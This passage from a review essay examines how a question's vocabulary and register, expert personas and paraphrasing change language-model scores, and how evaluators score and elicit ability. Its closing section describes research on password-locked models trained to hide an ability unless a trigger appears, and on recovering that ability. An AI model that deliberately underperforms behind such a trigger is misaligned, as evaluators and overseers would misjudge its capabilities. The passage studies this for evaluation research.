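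They also concede that the biographies were caricatures and that people rarely introduce themselves this way. Later work supports the basic finding. *Who's Asking?* describes a case in which a user's self-description changed whether the model answered a factual question correctly. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B and concluded that cues to a user's identity change the answer the model gives but leave its internal knowledge much the same. If that is right, the model performs worse in these cases without being less capable. It is unclear how much of the effect remains in the strongest current models.

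### Telling a model that it is an expert

Many people try to get better answers by opening a prompt with something like "You are a cardiologist". This gives the model different evidence than writing in expert register does, though the two are easy to confuse.

| What the user does | Example | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Writes as an expert | "What is the pathogenesis of acute myocardial infarction?" | the technical terms, and a hint that the asker has medical training |
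| Describes the asker | "I am a cardiologist. What causes a heart attack?" | the asker's training, but no technical terms |
| Assigns a role | "You are a cardiologist. What causes a heart attack?" | who should seem to be answering |

Someone who knows no cardiology can still tell a model to act as a cardiologist. That role doesn't directly identify the person asking, and it could even lead the model to infer that the person is a patient, since people who ask cardiologists plain questions usually are. Tests of assigned roles therefore can't show whether a cardiologist's own wording would help.

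Early papers reported that giving a model a role improved its reasoning and other abilities. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used roles to improve performance and found that 15 had tested only OpenAI's models. Some papers had no comparison without a role, and others made unequal comparisons, such as having a stronger model process the answers given in a role.

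Controlled tests of factual accuracy have been much less encouraging. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) tested many roles with four model families on 2,410 factual questions and found no overall improvement. Picking the best role for each question afterwards raised accuracy a lot, but methods for choosing that role in advance often did no better than picking one at random. With enough roles to choose from, some will produce the right answer by luck, much as repeated attempts would.

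Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks. Expert roles helped or made no significant difference in 78–100% of the tasks, depending on the model and kind of role. A general role such as "expert in biology" brought no significant gain on average. Narrower roles did, but another model wrote them after reading each question, so they could be as specific as "expert in Minoan civilization". Such a role names the question's topic, and the gain may come from that cue rather than from playing an expert. Irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour often lowered scores, in the worst case by almost 30 points.

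Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a short role and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but miscounted the outcomes when given the role of a mathematics expert. Expert roles did improve scores for writing, extracting information and some science answers, which the researchers attributed mainly to better format and tone.

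Newer models show a similar split. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real requests in which users had assigned a role, and ran each request with and without the role on eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A judge model rated the answers of seven models as showing deeper expertise with the role, by 7.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.4 and almost 20 for some versions of Qwen3.5. Claude's score hardly changed. The gains remained after the researchers adjusted for the answers being longer. One request, for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, got a generic answer without the role. With "as a data scientist" added, the answer explained why the usual treatment with fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury.

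The model evidently had that knowledge but left it out, so a grader who rewards depth would have underrated the model on the version without a role. It is much less certain that the roles made answers more correct, because whether correctness rose or fell depended on which model judged the answers. Ji and colleagues had also attached requirements that a program could check without a judge model, such as an exact number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. All eight models met these requirements less often in a role, by 17 to 30 points. An automatic grader that requires a fixed format could therefore report a loss of ability when the model had given a deeper answer in the wrong format.

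## Experiments that change the vocabulary and keep the question

Comparing patients' real questions with exam questions would not isolate the effect of vocabulary, because the two also differ in the information they contain. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that patients' questions are often short and leave out clinical details that a doctor would have to ask about, while exam questions are long, technical and designed to contain everything needed for one right answer. *Am I eligible?* (2025), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, adds that patients tend to describe medical concepts less precisely than professionals do, and in more words. Isolating the effect of vocabulary therefore requires pairs of questions that contain the same information but use different vocabulary.

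A few experiments, most of them in medicine, come close to changing only the vocabulary of a question. The one that best kept the facts the same found almost no effect on current models. Larger effects appear mainly where the new wording also changed the facts, or where a model may have memorised the original question.

### Complete records and supplied documents

Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, took 400 outpatient and emergency cases from a hospital affiliated with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, covering 35 common conditions. For each case, Xia listed the facts that every version had to contain: when the illness began, what set it off, the main symptom, the accompanying symptoms, and important symptoms the patient did not have. Xia then produced six versions of each case, one in ordinary medical-record prose and five in very polite, low-education,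 very anxious, dialectal and high-health-literacy registers. The low-education version replaced medical terms with everyday words and had simpler or broken sentences, while the high-literacy version used precise terms and numbers. Xia rejected any version that departed from the list of facts, and bilingual clinical staff prepared the versions in both Chinese and English.

Eight models answered every version three times in each language, for a total of 115,200 answers. Each answer named the most likely diagnosis, some alternatives, the next steps and the warning signs. In Chinese, GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was 97.9% in its worst register and 99.1% in its best. Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 97.5% to 98.2% and Gemini 4 Carbon from 96.7% to 97.8%. Qwen4-Max and GPT-6.2 Sol were a little less accurate, at 91–96%, and each varied by just under 3 points. The English results were similar, and no model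 got steadily worse as the wording moved away from record prose.

A study can be too small to detect a difference that exists, so Xia used an equivalence test. Two results count as equivalent if the whole 95% confidence interval for their difference falls within a margin set in advance, here 3 percentage points either way. The intervals for the three most accurate models fell within it. For Qwen4-Max and GPT-6.2 Sol, five of the intervals extended past the margin, by up to 1.83 points. The experiment therefore makes a register gap of more than about 5 points very unlikely for any of the five models on this task.

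Accuracy was near 98%, or about eight misses in 400 cases, so expert wording could barely raise it. Plain wording had plenty of room to lower it but didn't. The other three models scored roughly 54–84%, so their accuracy could have moved in either direction, but it varied by only 1.8 to 3.4 points across registers. Xia left them out of the main analysis because their answers changed so much between identical runs (MedGemma 1.5 4B gave the same leading diagnosis all three times in only 17.8% of cases). Averaged over 400 cases, that noise could hide a difference of a few points but not a large one. So the ceiling probably doesn't fully explain the result.

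The bigger limitation is that Xia chose common conditions with typical symptoms and complete information, while any help from cueing should be greatest for obscure facts. Every message also named the hospital department and set out the case in labelled fields, under a fixed instruction to diagnose, so even the most colloquial version was recognisably part of a medical record. Somebody typing a question into an ordinary chatbot doesn't give the model this context, so the experiment may understate both cueing and the effect of who seems to be asking.

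Xia also compared the full text of the answers, using the Jaccard coefficient:

J(A, B) = (items in both A and B) / (items in A or B or both)

Here A and B are the sets of character pairs (in Chinese) or words (in English) in two answers. For the five leading models in Chinese, two answers to the same version had an average J of 0.64. The average was only 0.004 to 0.016 lower for answers to versions in different registers. J measures shared text, not shared meaning, although Xia calls it semantic similarity. Changing "go to hospital today" to "go to hospital if it gets worse" would barely affect the score. A case-by-case check of Gemini 4 Carbon is more convincing. The wording of its main diagnosis differed between the record-prose and low-education versions in 22 of the 400 cases, each time only in detail.

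The overlap measure can't show whether advice about urgency changed. A model could give an anxious patient the same diagnosis as a calm one and still recommend a different level of care, and Gourabathina and colleagues found that a dramatic tone changed where models sent patients. Xia suggests instead that the earlier effects arise in conversations, where a patient's style can change what the model asks next and therefore which facts it receives. That may be true of some studies, but Gourabathina and colleagues saw changes in answers to single messages.

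Yun and colleagues also found almost no effect of vocabulary, using a different measure. They asked each treatment question twice in the same words and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether each answer concluded from the trials that the outcome was higher, lower, unchanged or uncertain. Across eight models, the two answers agreed 76.1% of the time for technical questions and 75.5% for plain ones, a difference well within chance (p = 0.86). The method could detect differences of a few points, since agreement fell by 4.6 points in technical language and 3.6 in plain language when one of the two questions was instead negative ("How ineffective is X for Y?").

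These figures measure how consistent a model's answers are within each style, not whether they are correct or whether they match across styles. A model that always answered that a treatment works when the question was technical, and always answered that it doesn't when the question was plain, would have 100% agreement in both styles.

The summaries that accompanied each question may also have hidden a difference in recall. They described about five clinical trials on average, in technical language, so a model given "womb cancer" in the question could find the expert terms a few lines later. Yun and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the result. The change in wording was also fairly mild. The median score on an automatic scale of medical jargon from 1 to 6 fell from 4.52 to 3.83, and some terms stayed the same because they had no simpler form.

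Wording may matter more when a system has to find its own documents, because a search engine responds to the words it receives, and a plain query might well bring back less specialised pages. Yun and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 with web search fully supported only 30% of its answers to the public's questions and did better on medical experts' questions. The two sets of questions were not matched for content, so the difference could come from what people asked as well as how they asked it.

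### Grading by the expert's words

The grading method can create a register gap even when the answers are equally good. Xia demonstrated this by rescoring the same answers by the share of keywords from the original list of facts that reappeared in them. For the five leading models in Chinese, this score fell from 37.1% with record prose to 30.3% with low-education wording. The 6.85-point drop was highly statistically significant, and on its own it would look like good evidence that plain wording makes models lose clinical information.

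Nearly all of the drop came from the main symptom, for which the match rate fell from 40.4% to 10.7%. The keyword list might contain "retrosternal crushing pain" when the patient had said "a heavy pressure in the chest". Models tended to repeat the patient's phrase, so the symptom was counted as missing. The rate for accompanying symptoms hardly changed. The overall rate also did not change when Xia used the high-literacy register, even though those versions were about 41% longer than record prose, so rewriting in itself did not cause the drop.

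(The two descriptions of the pain are not perfectly equivalent. "Retrosternal" places it behind the breastbone, which "in the chest" doesn't. Even an experiment with a checklist of facts can lose a little precision in translation.)

The false drop was largest in the three most accurate models, at 8.9 to 10.9 points, and smallest in GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.3. The more accurate models were apparently more likely to adopt the patient's words. An evaluator who graded by keyword could therefore report the largest register gap in models whose diagnostic accuracy showed no such gap. Xia's accuracy score also relied on matching text. In Chinese, a diagnosis counted as correct only if it contained the reference name, so a model that answered a plain-speaking patient with a lay name for the disease would have lost marks. The scoring was thus more likely to exaggerate a harm from plain wording than to hide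 one, which makes the stable accuracy more persuasive.

### Synonyms that carry different information

The closest test outside medicine is in physical chemistry. In *From Canonical to Complex*, Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025) wrote a set of four-option undergraduate thermodynamics questions, 33 of them without diagrams. GPT-4o reworded these in different ways, moderately or severely, and then answered them ten times in each form. It got 52% right with the original wording.

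| What the rewording damaged | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Technical terms | 53% | 49% |
| Spelling and punctuation | 52% | 41% |
| Clarity and accuracy | 40% | 43% |

Even severe replacement of technical terms lowered scores by only 3 points, about one question in 33. Each score has a margin of about 1.5 points from run-to-run variation alone, so the drop could easily be chance. Making the questions vaguer lowered scores by 9 to 12 points.

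The example from Geißler and colleagues suggests that the severe version lost information as well as jargon. In the original, the question is which process of an ideal gas leaves its internal energy and enthalpy unchanged while the total Gibbs energy of the gas and its surroundings falls. (Enthalpy and Gibbs energy are quantities that physicists calculate from a system's energy, pressure, temperature and entropy.) In the severe version, the question is "what kind of gas step" does this. That version doesn't specify an ideal gas, and it replaces the fall in Gibbs energy with an overall energy change that is "negative for everything", which a careful student might object to because energy is conserved. If other questions have the same problem, some of the 3 points come from missing or wrong information, and the effect of the words alone is even smaller.

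Much of the technical language also remained. Every version of that question kept the symbols for internal energy and enthalpy, which may point the model to thermodynamics as strongly as any word. This could explain why the moderate version didn't hurt performance even though it changed "process" to "phase", which means something different to a physicist. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o could handle some odd synonyms in a familiar setting, but it doesn't show how the model would do with a fully plain description.

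It is unclear which questions the researchers altered. Their methods section describes a subset that GPT-4o usually answered correctly. Using this subset would bias the comparison, because perfect scores can only fall, and questions GPT-4o had answered correctly by luck would tend to do worse on a second attempt whatever their wording. But the results cover all 33 text questions, and the starting score of 52% fits the full set, on which GPT-4o scored 36–54% with 17 different instructions, so this bias probably had little effect. GPT-4o is also a fairly old model, and the researchers did not try the altered wording on several others in the same article that scored above 80% on the original questions.

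Drug names look like an easier case, because a brand name and a generic name refer to the same product. The choice of name also reflects a real difference between lay and professional speech, since patients often say "Tylenol" or "Advil" where a textbook uses the generic name. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) had physicians identify equivalent names and swapped them in questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, and performance fell by 1–10%.

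Not knowing that two names refer to the same drug is unlikely to explain the models' lower scores. *When helpfulness backfires*, a later study of false medical information, found that models such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 could match the brand and generic names of its test drugs almost perfectly. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the test questions had leaked into widely used training data. A model that had memorised a question with its original drug name would be less likely to recognise it after the swap, so it would do worse whether the new name was brand or generic.

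This problem affects any experiment that rewrites a public exam. The original is usually in expert register and may be in the training data, while the plain version is new. If a model has memorised the original, expert wording can appear to improve its score. The experiments with Xia's hospital records and Geißler and colleagues' new questions are less exposed to this problem and show the smallest effects, but they also use different models and tasks from the drug-name test.

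Brand and generic names may not carry equal information. Many generic names end in syllables that indicate the drug's class, such as "-olol" or "-pril". *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), from the US research institute Ai2, describes a study of the institute's open model Olmo 3. The model appeared to rely on these endings for 12–18% of the drugs in the study, and for another 51–59% it showed little sign of knowing anything specific to the drug. A brand name and a generic name are therefore equivalent only for a solver who already knows the drug. "Atenolol" and "Tenormin" are the same medicine, but a model that has never learned about it can tell that it is a beta-blocker only from the generic name.

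The drug-name experiment by Gallifant and colleagues is mainly of historical interest. It showed early on that harmless-looking synonyms can change a score, but it used models from 2024 or earlier, so its figures shouldn't be applied to current ones.

### Specific words and missing words

In the master's thesis *Prompt Engineering* (University of Göttingen), Schreiter (2024) tested the effect of word specificity by replacing nouns, verbs or adjectives in questions with broader or narrower ones. The questions came from MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics) and GSM8K (school arithmetic), and covered science, medicine and law. The models tested were Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large 2, Granite 13B and Flan-T5-XL.

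The replacements came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree from general to specific. Schreiter scored a noun or verb as

specificity = d + log((1 + n)/N) − log(l)

where d is the word's depth in the tree, n is the number of narrower terms below it, N is the size of the tree, and l is the number of meanings the word has. Depth makes sense as a measure, since "poodle" lies below "dog". The second term seems to point the wrong way. It rises with n, so if two words are equally deep and have equally many meanings, the one with more kinds below it counts as more specific.

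Schreiter replaced 33%, 67% or 100% of the eligible words in each set of questions with words of low, medium or high specificity. These nine combinations, plus the original, gave ten versions of each set. Schreiter then correlated average specificity with accuracy across the ten versions, separately for each model and set of questions, and separately for nouns and verbs. Too few questions had enough replaceable adjectives for a useful comparison.

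Five of the 24 correlations were statistically significant, all of them negative, meaning that more specific wording went with lower accuracy. About one in 24 would be significant by chance. Two remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, both for verbs in school arithmetic (Llama at −0.89 and Mistral at −0.87). The verb in an arithmetic problem often indicates whether to add or subtract, so changing "gives" or "buys" may change the calculation.

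The method's main weakness is that the new words often meant something else. Schreiter's own example replaces "dog" with "poodle", which adds a fact that wasn't in the question. Another example contrasts "infection" with "sepsis", a life-threatening reaction to infection that a doctor would treat differently. The program also relied on a model to identify which meaning of a word was intended, and that model was right in about 79% of a small test sample. Broader words lowered scores too. Mistral Large 2 had its largest loss, 0.154 on the thesis's accuracy scale, when all eligible nouns were made less specific. If both narrower and broader replacements lower the score, replacement itself probably causes much of the loss.

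The thesis's more positive finding is that all four models supposedly do best in a middle range of specificity, which for nouns centres on scores of about 19 to 20. Schreiter found this range by sorting the original questions by specificity and counting the correct answers at each level, but that count depends on how many questions each level contains. If a model got 60% of 1,000 moderately specific questions right and 80% of 100 highly specific ones, the counts would be 600 and 80, and the middle range would look far better even though the model did worse there.

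Four models that answered the same questions would also peak in about the same place, because the questions cluster there. The agreement between models makes the range look general, but this artefact would produce the same agreement. Schreiter also chose the range from the results without testing it on new questions, so even a real peak could be partly luck. There is no good reason to adjust a prompt to fit the range.

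*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) removed the content words from questions about cause and effect and put placeholders in their place, so that "smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂. In one set of questions, CLadder, the text supplies all the probabilities needed for the answer, so somebody who reasons from those numbers alone should do equally well with words or placeholders. On questions about the effect of an intervention, nine large open-weight models lost 6.7 points on average with the placeholders.

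The loss was much greater, at 29.6 and 18.0 points, on two sets of common-sense questions in which the placeholders replaced every noun. Nobody can use common sense to work out what would have happened if an X₁ had fallen on an X₂, so a low score on these questions doesn't show that a model needs a particular vocabulary.

The CLadder result is more informative. In a test of five smaller models, the gap was large for familiar stories about vaccines and smoking but disappeared on questions that had used made-up words from the start, so placeholders are not confusing in themselves. The models were evidently using what they knew about the real subject even when the question didn't require it. Content words served as cues here, but they were everyday words such as "smoking" and "cancer". Yu and Zhou show that models do worse when they can't tell what a question is about, but most plain versions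 of a technical question still make the subject clear.

In legal writing, expertise often shows in what a writer adds. A lawyer's complaint to a bank, for example, would probably cite the relevant law. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) rules out such additions when it uses a model to rewrite consumer complaints in plain, formal or simple English. The model must keep every date, amount and allegation, along with how certain the writer sounds, and must not add legal references. The formal version therefore sounds more professional without containing any more law. This allows a clean comparison of style, but it leaves out much of the jargon that distinguishes a lawyer from a careful layperson.

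### Dense terminology in instructions

Technical vocabulary can also appear in the instructions that accompany a question. Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, studied the common software engineering task of sorting a program's requirements into functional ones (what the program must do) and non-functional ones (how well, how fast or how securely it must do it). They had Qwen3 32B rewrite 100 pairs of definitions of these two classes into 9,000 variants, each time asking for more, less or the same amount of some linguistic feature, such as sentence length. Five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters then classified the same 625 requirements with every variant.

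The researchers measured 124 features of each variant and trained a statistical model to predict its F1 score, which combines the share of a class's items that the evaluated model finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. The predictions accounted for about 42% of the variation in scores between variants. Scores tended to be lower for definitions with many noun compounds ("performance efficiency"), long words ("maintainability") and long lists joined by "and", one of which had 23 items. Variety of vocabulary made no difference. Much of the wording associated with lower scores came from an international standard for software quality, so expert register went with worse performance here.

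Motger and colleagues conclude that prompt writers should keep the technical terms a task needs and drop those that only make the text denser. They also recommend unpacking compounds, for example by writing "requirements about system quality" instead of "system quality requirements". The two phrases contain the same terms and information but differ in grammar, which suggests that an experiment on expert prose should vary terms and sentence structure separately.

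The evidence for this advice is correlational, although the researchers produced the variants on purpose. When asked to reduce a feature, the rewriting model moved fewer than half of the features in the right direction, and it could change several at once. A definition that lists 23 items also differs in content from one that lists three. Each original pair has 90 variants, so the statistical model may partly have learned to recognise good and bad originals. The researchers apparently did not keep variants of one original together when they divided the data for training and checking, so the 42% may be too high.

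F1 scores had a standard deviation of about 0.075 across the variants, which is not trivial. But results from small models on a sorting task are a poor guide to what a leading model can recall about a specialised subject. The study is most useful as a counterexample to the idea that more expert language is always better.

The table sets out the direction and size of each result, with its main flaw.

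| Experiment | Direction and size | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Xia | No consistent direction; under 3 points in five leading models | Common conditions, and scores close to the maximum |
| Yun and colleagues | Agreement 0.6 points higher for technical questions; not significant | Measures consistency, with the documents supplied |
| Geißler and colleagues | 1 point up with moderate loss of terms, 3 points down with severe loss | One older model and 33 questions; some rewording lost facts |
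| Schreiter | 19 of 24 correlations not significant, the other five against specific words | Replacements changed the meaning |
| Gallifant and colleagues | 1–10% lower after swapping drug names | Models may have memorised the original questions |
| Motger and colleagues | Dense terminology went with lower scores; effect of terms alone unknown | Correlational, and limited to small models |
| Yu and Zhou | 6.7 to 29.6 points lower with placeholders | Removes information and leaves register aside |

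## Wording effects compared with other ways of drawing out ability

The vocabulary experiments that came closest to holding the facts constant found differences of a few percentage points at most. Whether a few points matter depends on what else affects scores. Rewording a question in the same register also changes them, and other methods, such as giving a model tools or training it further, can change them much more.

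### Ordinary paraphrases

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They kept the answer options unchanged and gave every version to 34 models. Averaged over the models, 15–30% of questions got more than one answer across the six wordings. Scores mostly fell, and on MMLU, 28 models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the originals, five scored about the same and one scored higher. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

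Lunardi and colleagues do not report how far scores fell on average when questions were paraphrased. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found drops of 6–10 points on science questions, but only for two small models. Some of the loss may come from models having memorised the original questions, and some from faulty paraphrases, since Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked theirs by hand. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier and had to answer with a single number, without reasoning first.

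Among models of up to 15 billion parameters, the less accurate ones answered more consistently, which puzzled the researchers. Some weak models may have chosen the same option number every time, which would explain why four of the weakest have identical scores on all six benchmarks. Among larger models, accuracy and consistency rose together.

Early work on formatting reported much bigger effects. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that changing the layout of prompts without changing their meaning could shift accuracy by up to 76 points. According to *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), this happened with open models that had a few worked examples in the prompt. The result is now mostly of historical interest, partly because later work found that grading caused many such shifts.

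In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. Gemma 2's accuracy on a science test had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when the grader compared the probabilities the model gave each option. The standard deviation fell to half a point when another model judged whether the written answer was right. Human graders largely agreed with that model's judgments. Xia's keyword score was misleading in a similar way.

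The templates changed the instructions and the answer format but not the questions, so this doesn't show that rewording a question is harmless. Average scores also stayed stable while results on individual questions changed. Human graders gave the same verdict under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions they checked, but for only 52% of the graduate-level questions in GPQA Diamond.

### Whether sensitivity shrinks as models improve

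Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that models stop being sensitive to wording once they master a task. They tested nine open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large 3, on 100 items from each of six benchmarks. They ran every item in 24 setups, combining two wordings of the instructions, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of noise (such as random characters around the prompt) and two settings for randomness. They counted a model as robust on an item if it gave the same answer in all 24 setups.

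Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On the easy task of judging whether film reviews were positive, models scored 95–97% and were robust on 81–94% of the reviews. Chance agreement at that accuracy would have made them robust on only 33–54%, but this baseline assumes that every review is equally hard. A model that almost always classified most reviews correctly and a few incorrectly would easily exceed it, so the gap is weak evidence that mastery has any special effect on robustness.

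Mastery of a task also doesn't fully determine robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b were within a percentage point of each other in accuracy, yet one was robust on 78% of items and the other on 56%. The wording of the instructions had no statistically significant effect on accuracy in any of the six benchmarks, but this was a weak test because each benchmark used only two wordings.

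Newer models are still somewhat sensitive. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models worked as agents with tools on GAIA, a set of research tasks, and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, and the researchers measured

prompt robustness = min( accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on originals, 1 )

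Many models lost accuracy on the paraphrases, and the newest were generally only modestly better. Harder GAIA tasks were not systematically more sensitive to paraphrasing. That doesn't fit well with the argument about mastery, although GAIA's difficulty levels are based on the number of steps and tools a task needs, which isn't quite the same as how well a given model has mastered it.

Part of the loss could be noise. The measure is capped at 1, so it counts unlucky losses on the paraphrases but not lucky gains, and the version of τ-bench that the researchers used has only 26 tasks, so each task is worth about 4 points. Sensitivity to wording also isn't guaranteed to fall as models improve. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that rate a robot's performance against a written instruction, and found that larger models tended to be more sensitive to the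 instruction's wording. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 steadier and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less steady.

Wording probably matters least on tasks that a model has mastered, which fits Xia's stable results at 98% accuracy. A register gap is more likely on tasks that a model can do only some of the time. Dangerous capabilities pass through that stage when they first appear, so finding no wording effect on an easy task is only mildly reassuring.

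### Right every time, on average, or at least once

An evaluator who has several wordings of each question can combine the results in different ways. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, define three scores. Write cᵢⱼ = 1 if the model gets question i right in wording j, and 0 if it doesn't. Then, averaging over all questions,

strict score = average over i of ( smallest cᵢⱼ over the wordings j )

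average score = average over i of ( mean of cᵢⱼ over the wordings j )

any-correct score = average over i of ( largest cᵢⱼ over the wordings j )

The strict score is the share of questions the model gets right in every wording, and the any-correct score is the share it gets right in at least one. The researchers tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics. A model wrote the paraphrases, some of them deliberately formal or casual, and automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. (The paper doesn't report results separately for formal and casual wording, which would have been useful here.)

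| Model and questions | Original wording | Strict | Average | Any-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 19.8% | 7.6% | 17.4% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 25.0% | 37.4% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 58.5% | 73.7% | 85.7% |

The average barely differs from the score on the original wording, but the strict and any-correct scores are far apart. Someone who relies on a model for medical advice should care about the strict score. A risk assessor may care more about the any-correct score, since a misuser who fails with one wording can try another. However, the misuser has to recognise the right answer, which is easy if it is a program they can test by running it but hard if it is a date and the model has given three different ones.

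The any-correct score has a trap, which is that it rises with the number of attempts even if wording has no effect at all. If a solver has a chance p of success on each of n independent attempts,

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly under each of ten wordings will succeed at least once 97% of the time. A model that knows nothing and guesses among five options has a 20% chance under each wording and will succeed at least once 89% of the time. An evaluator who reported that 89% as the guessing model's "latent ability" would be measuring the effect of repeated attempts.

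Faghih and colleagues reply that lucky guesses are rare when the model writes its own answer, because a question about a capital city has thousands of possible wrong answers. This is true if the model has no idea of the answer, but a model that has narrowed it to three cities is much more likely to guess correctly. The researchers also turned off random sampling so that differences would come from the wording, but this doesn't remove luck entirely. If two answers are almost tied, any small change to the prompt can change which one the model gives, and the wording that happened to work has no general advantage.

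Luck alone clearly doesn't explain the results. If GPT-4.1 had an independent 37.4% chance of answering each SimpleQA question correctly in each wording, it would get 99% of questions right in at least one of ten wordings, but it did so for only 49.2%. It got 25.0% right in every wording and 50.8% wrong in every wording, so the choice of wording didn't affect correctness for about three-quarters of the questions.

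The strict score can mislead in the other direction, because one faulty paraphrase can spoil a question. Human annotators disagreed with the automatic checks on about 3% of the SimpleQA paraphrases they examined. At that rate, roughly a fifth of questions with eight paraphrases each would have at least one that asked something different.

A fairer test of wording would give the model as many attempts at the original question, with random sampling on, as it gets across all the reworded versions. Only the reworded versions' additional successes over the original would then count as an effect of wording.

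### Choosing the best prompt fairly

Most evaluators try several prompts on a whole test and report the best score, which creates a smaller version of the error that comes from picking the best wording for each question. Suppose a model guesses at random on 100 yes-or-no questions, and an evaluator tries ten prompts. Each prompt will score about 50%, give or take 5 points, but the best of the ten will score about 58% on average. On new questions, that prompt would again score about 50%.

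An evaluator who tries plain, formal, clinical and textbook versions of a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one will usually find that some register seems to help, even if the differences are due to chance. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another removes this bias, because luck on the first set doesn't affect the score on the second. AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments includes avoiding data leakage, where information from the test questions influences the choice of method.

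Picking the best wording for each question is harder to justify, since a person who doesn't know the answer can't tell which wording worked. Faghih and colleagues tested a realistic alternative, in which the model paraphrased a SimpleQA question itself before answering. GPT-4.1 rose from 39.4% to 41.8% correct, far short of its any-correct score, and GPT-4o fell from 20.9% to 18.4%. GPT-3.5 rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer less often. Most of GPT-3.5's gain could therefore come from more guessing.

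### Tools, repeated attempts and further training

AISI's statement that elicitation can be worth five to twenty times more training compute cites only unnamed research. The figures match those of Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which is very probably the source. That paper puts different techniques on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain:

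gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the technique would need to do equally well. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute, so the gain is more than 20.

| Technique | Test | Gain | Cost of running the model |
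|---|---|---|---|
| A few worked examples in the prompt | Language tasks | More than 26 | 5–50 times higher |
| A request to reason step by step | Many benchmarks | More than 9 | 10 times higher |
| Training to use tools (Toolformer) | Facts, mathematics, dates | More than 20 | Unchanged |
| An agent scaffold | Programming | More than 10 | About 80 times higher |
| Rating 100 attempts and submitting the best | Mathematics | More than 26 | 200 times higher |

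Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they examined gave gains above 5 and many gave gains above 20, and several of these figures are lower bounds. AISI's wording, by contrast, suggests a maximum of 20. The team worked only from other researchers' published results and has little confidence in any single estimate. The gains also depend on the test. InstructGPT's training to follow instructions gave a gain in the thousands at following instructions but none on many other language tests.

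All of this evidence comes from models from 2023 or earlier. Current models already reason step by step and can use tools, so adding either to an evaluation probably raises scores less than it did then. Repeated attempts should still help, because even recent agents are inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and found that these agents often fail at tasks they solve on other attempts.

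Converting a 3-point register gap into this unit requires knowing how much extra compute would raise the score on the same test by 3 points. The first two techniques in the table show that changes to the prompt can have a substantial effect. Worked examples show the model what a good answer looks like, and asking for reasoning gets it to do more computation, while swapping "womb" for "uterine" does neither.

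### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

It is hard to know how well any of these methods works, because nobody knows a model's full ability in advance. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding an ability themselves, training a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The password is like an extreme case of jargon, because it brings out the whole ability, while an evaluator who doesn't know it sees only the weaker answers.

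The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, further training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model can learn so little from a one-letter answer. Training on one type of problem also recovered the ability on others. When good demonstrations weren't available, rewarding the model for good answers often worked, provided its answers were tolerable to begin with. This worked less well for explaining mistakes in code, and training on demonstrations never matched the password on that task.

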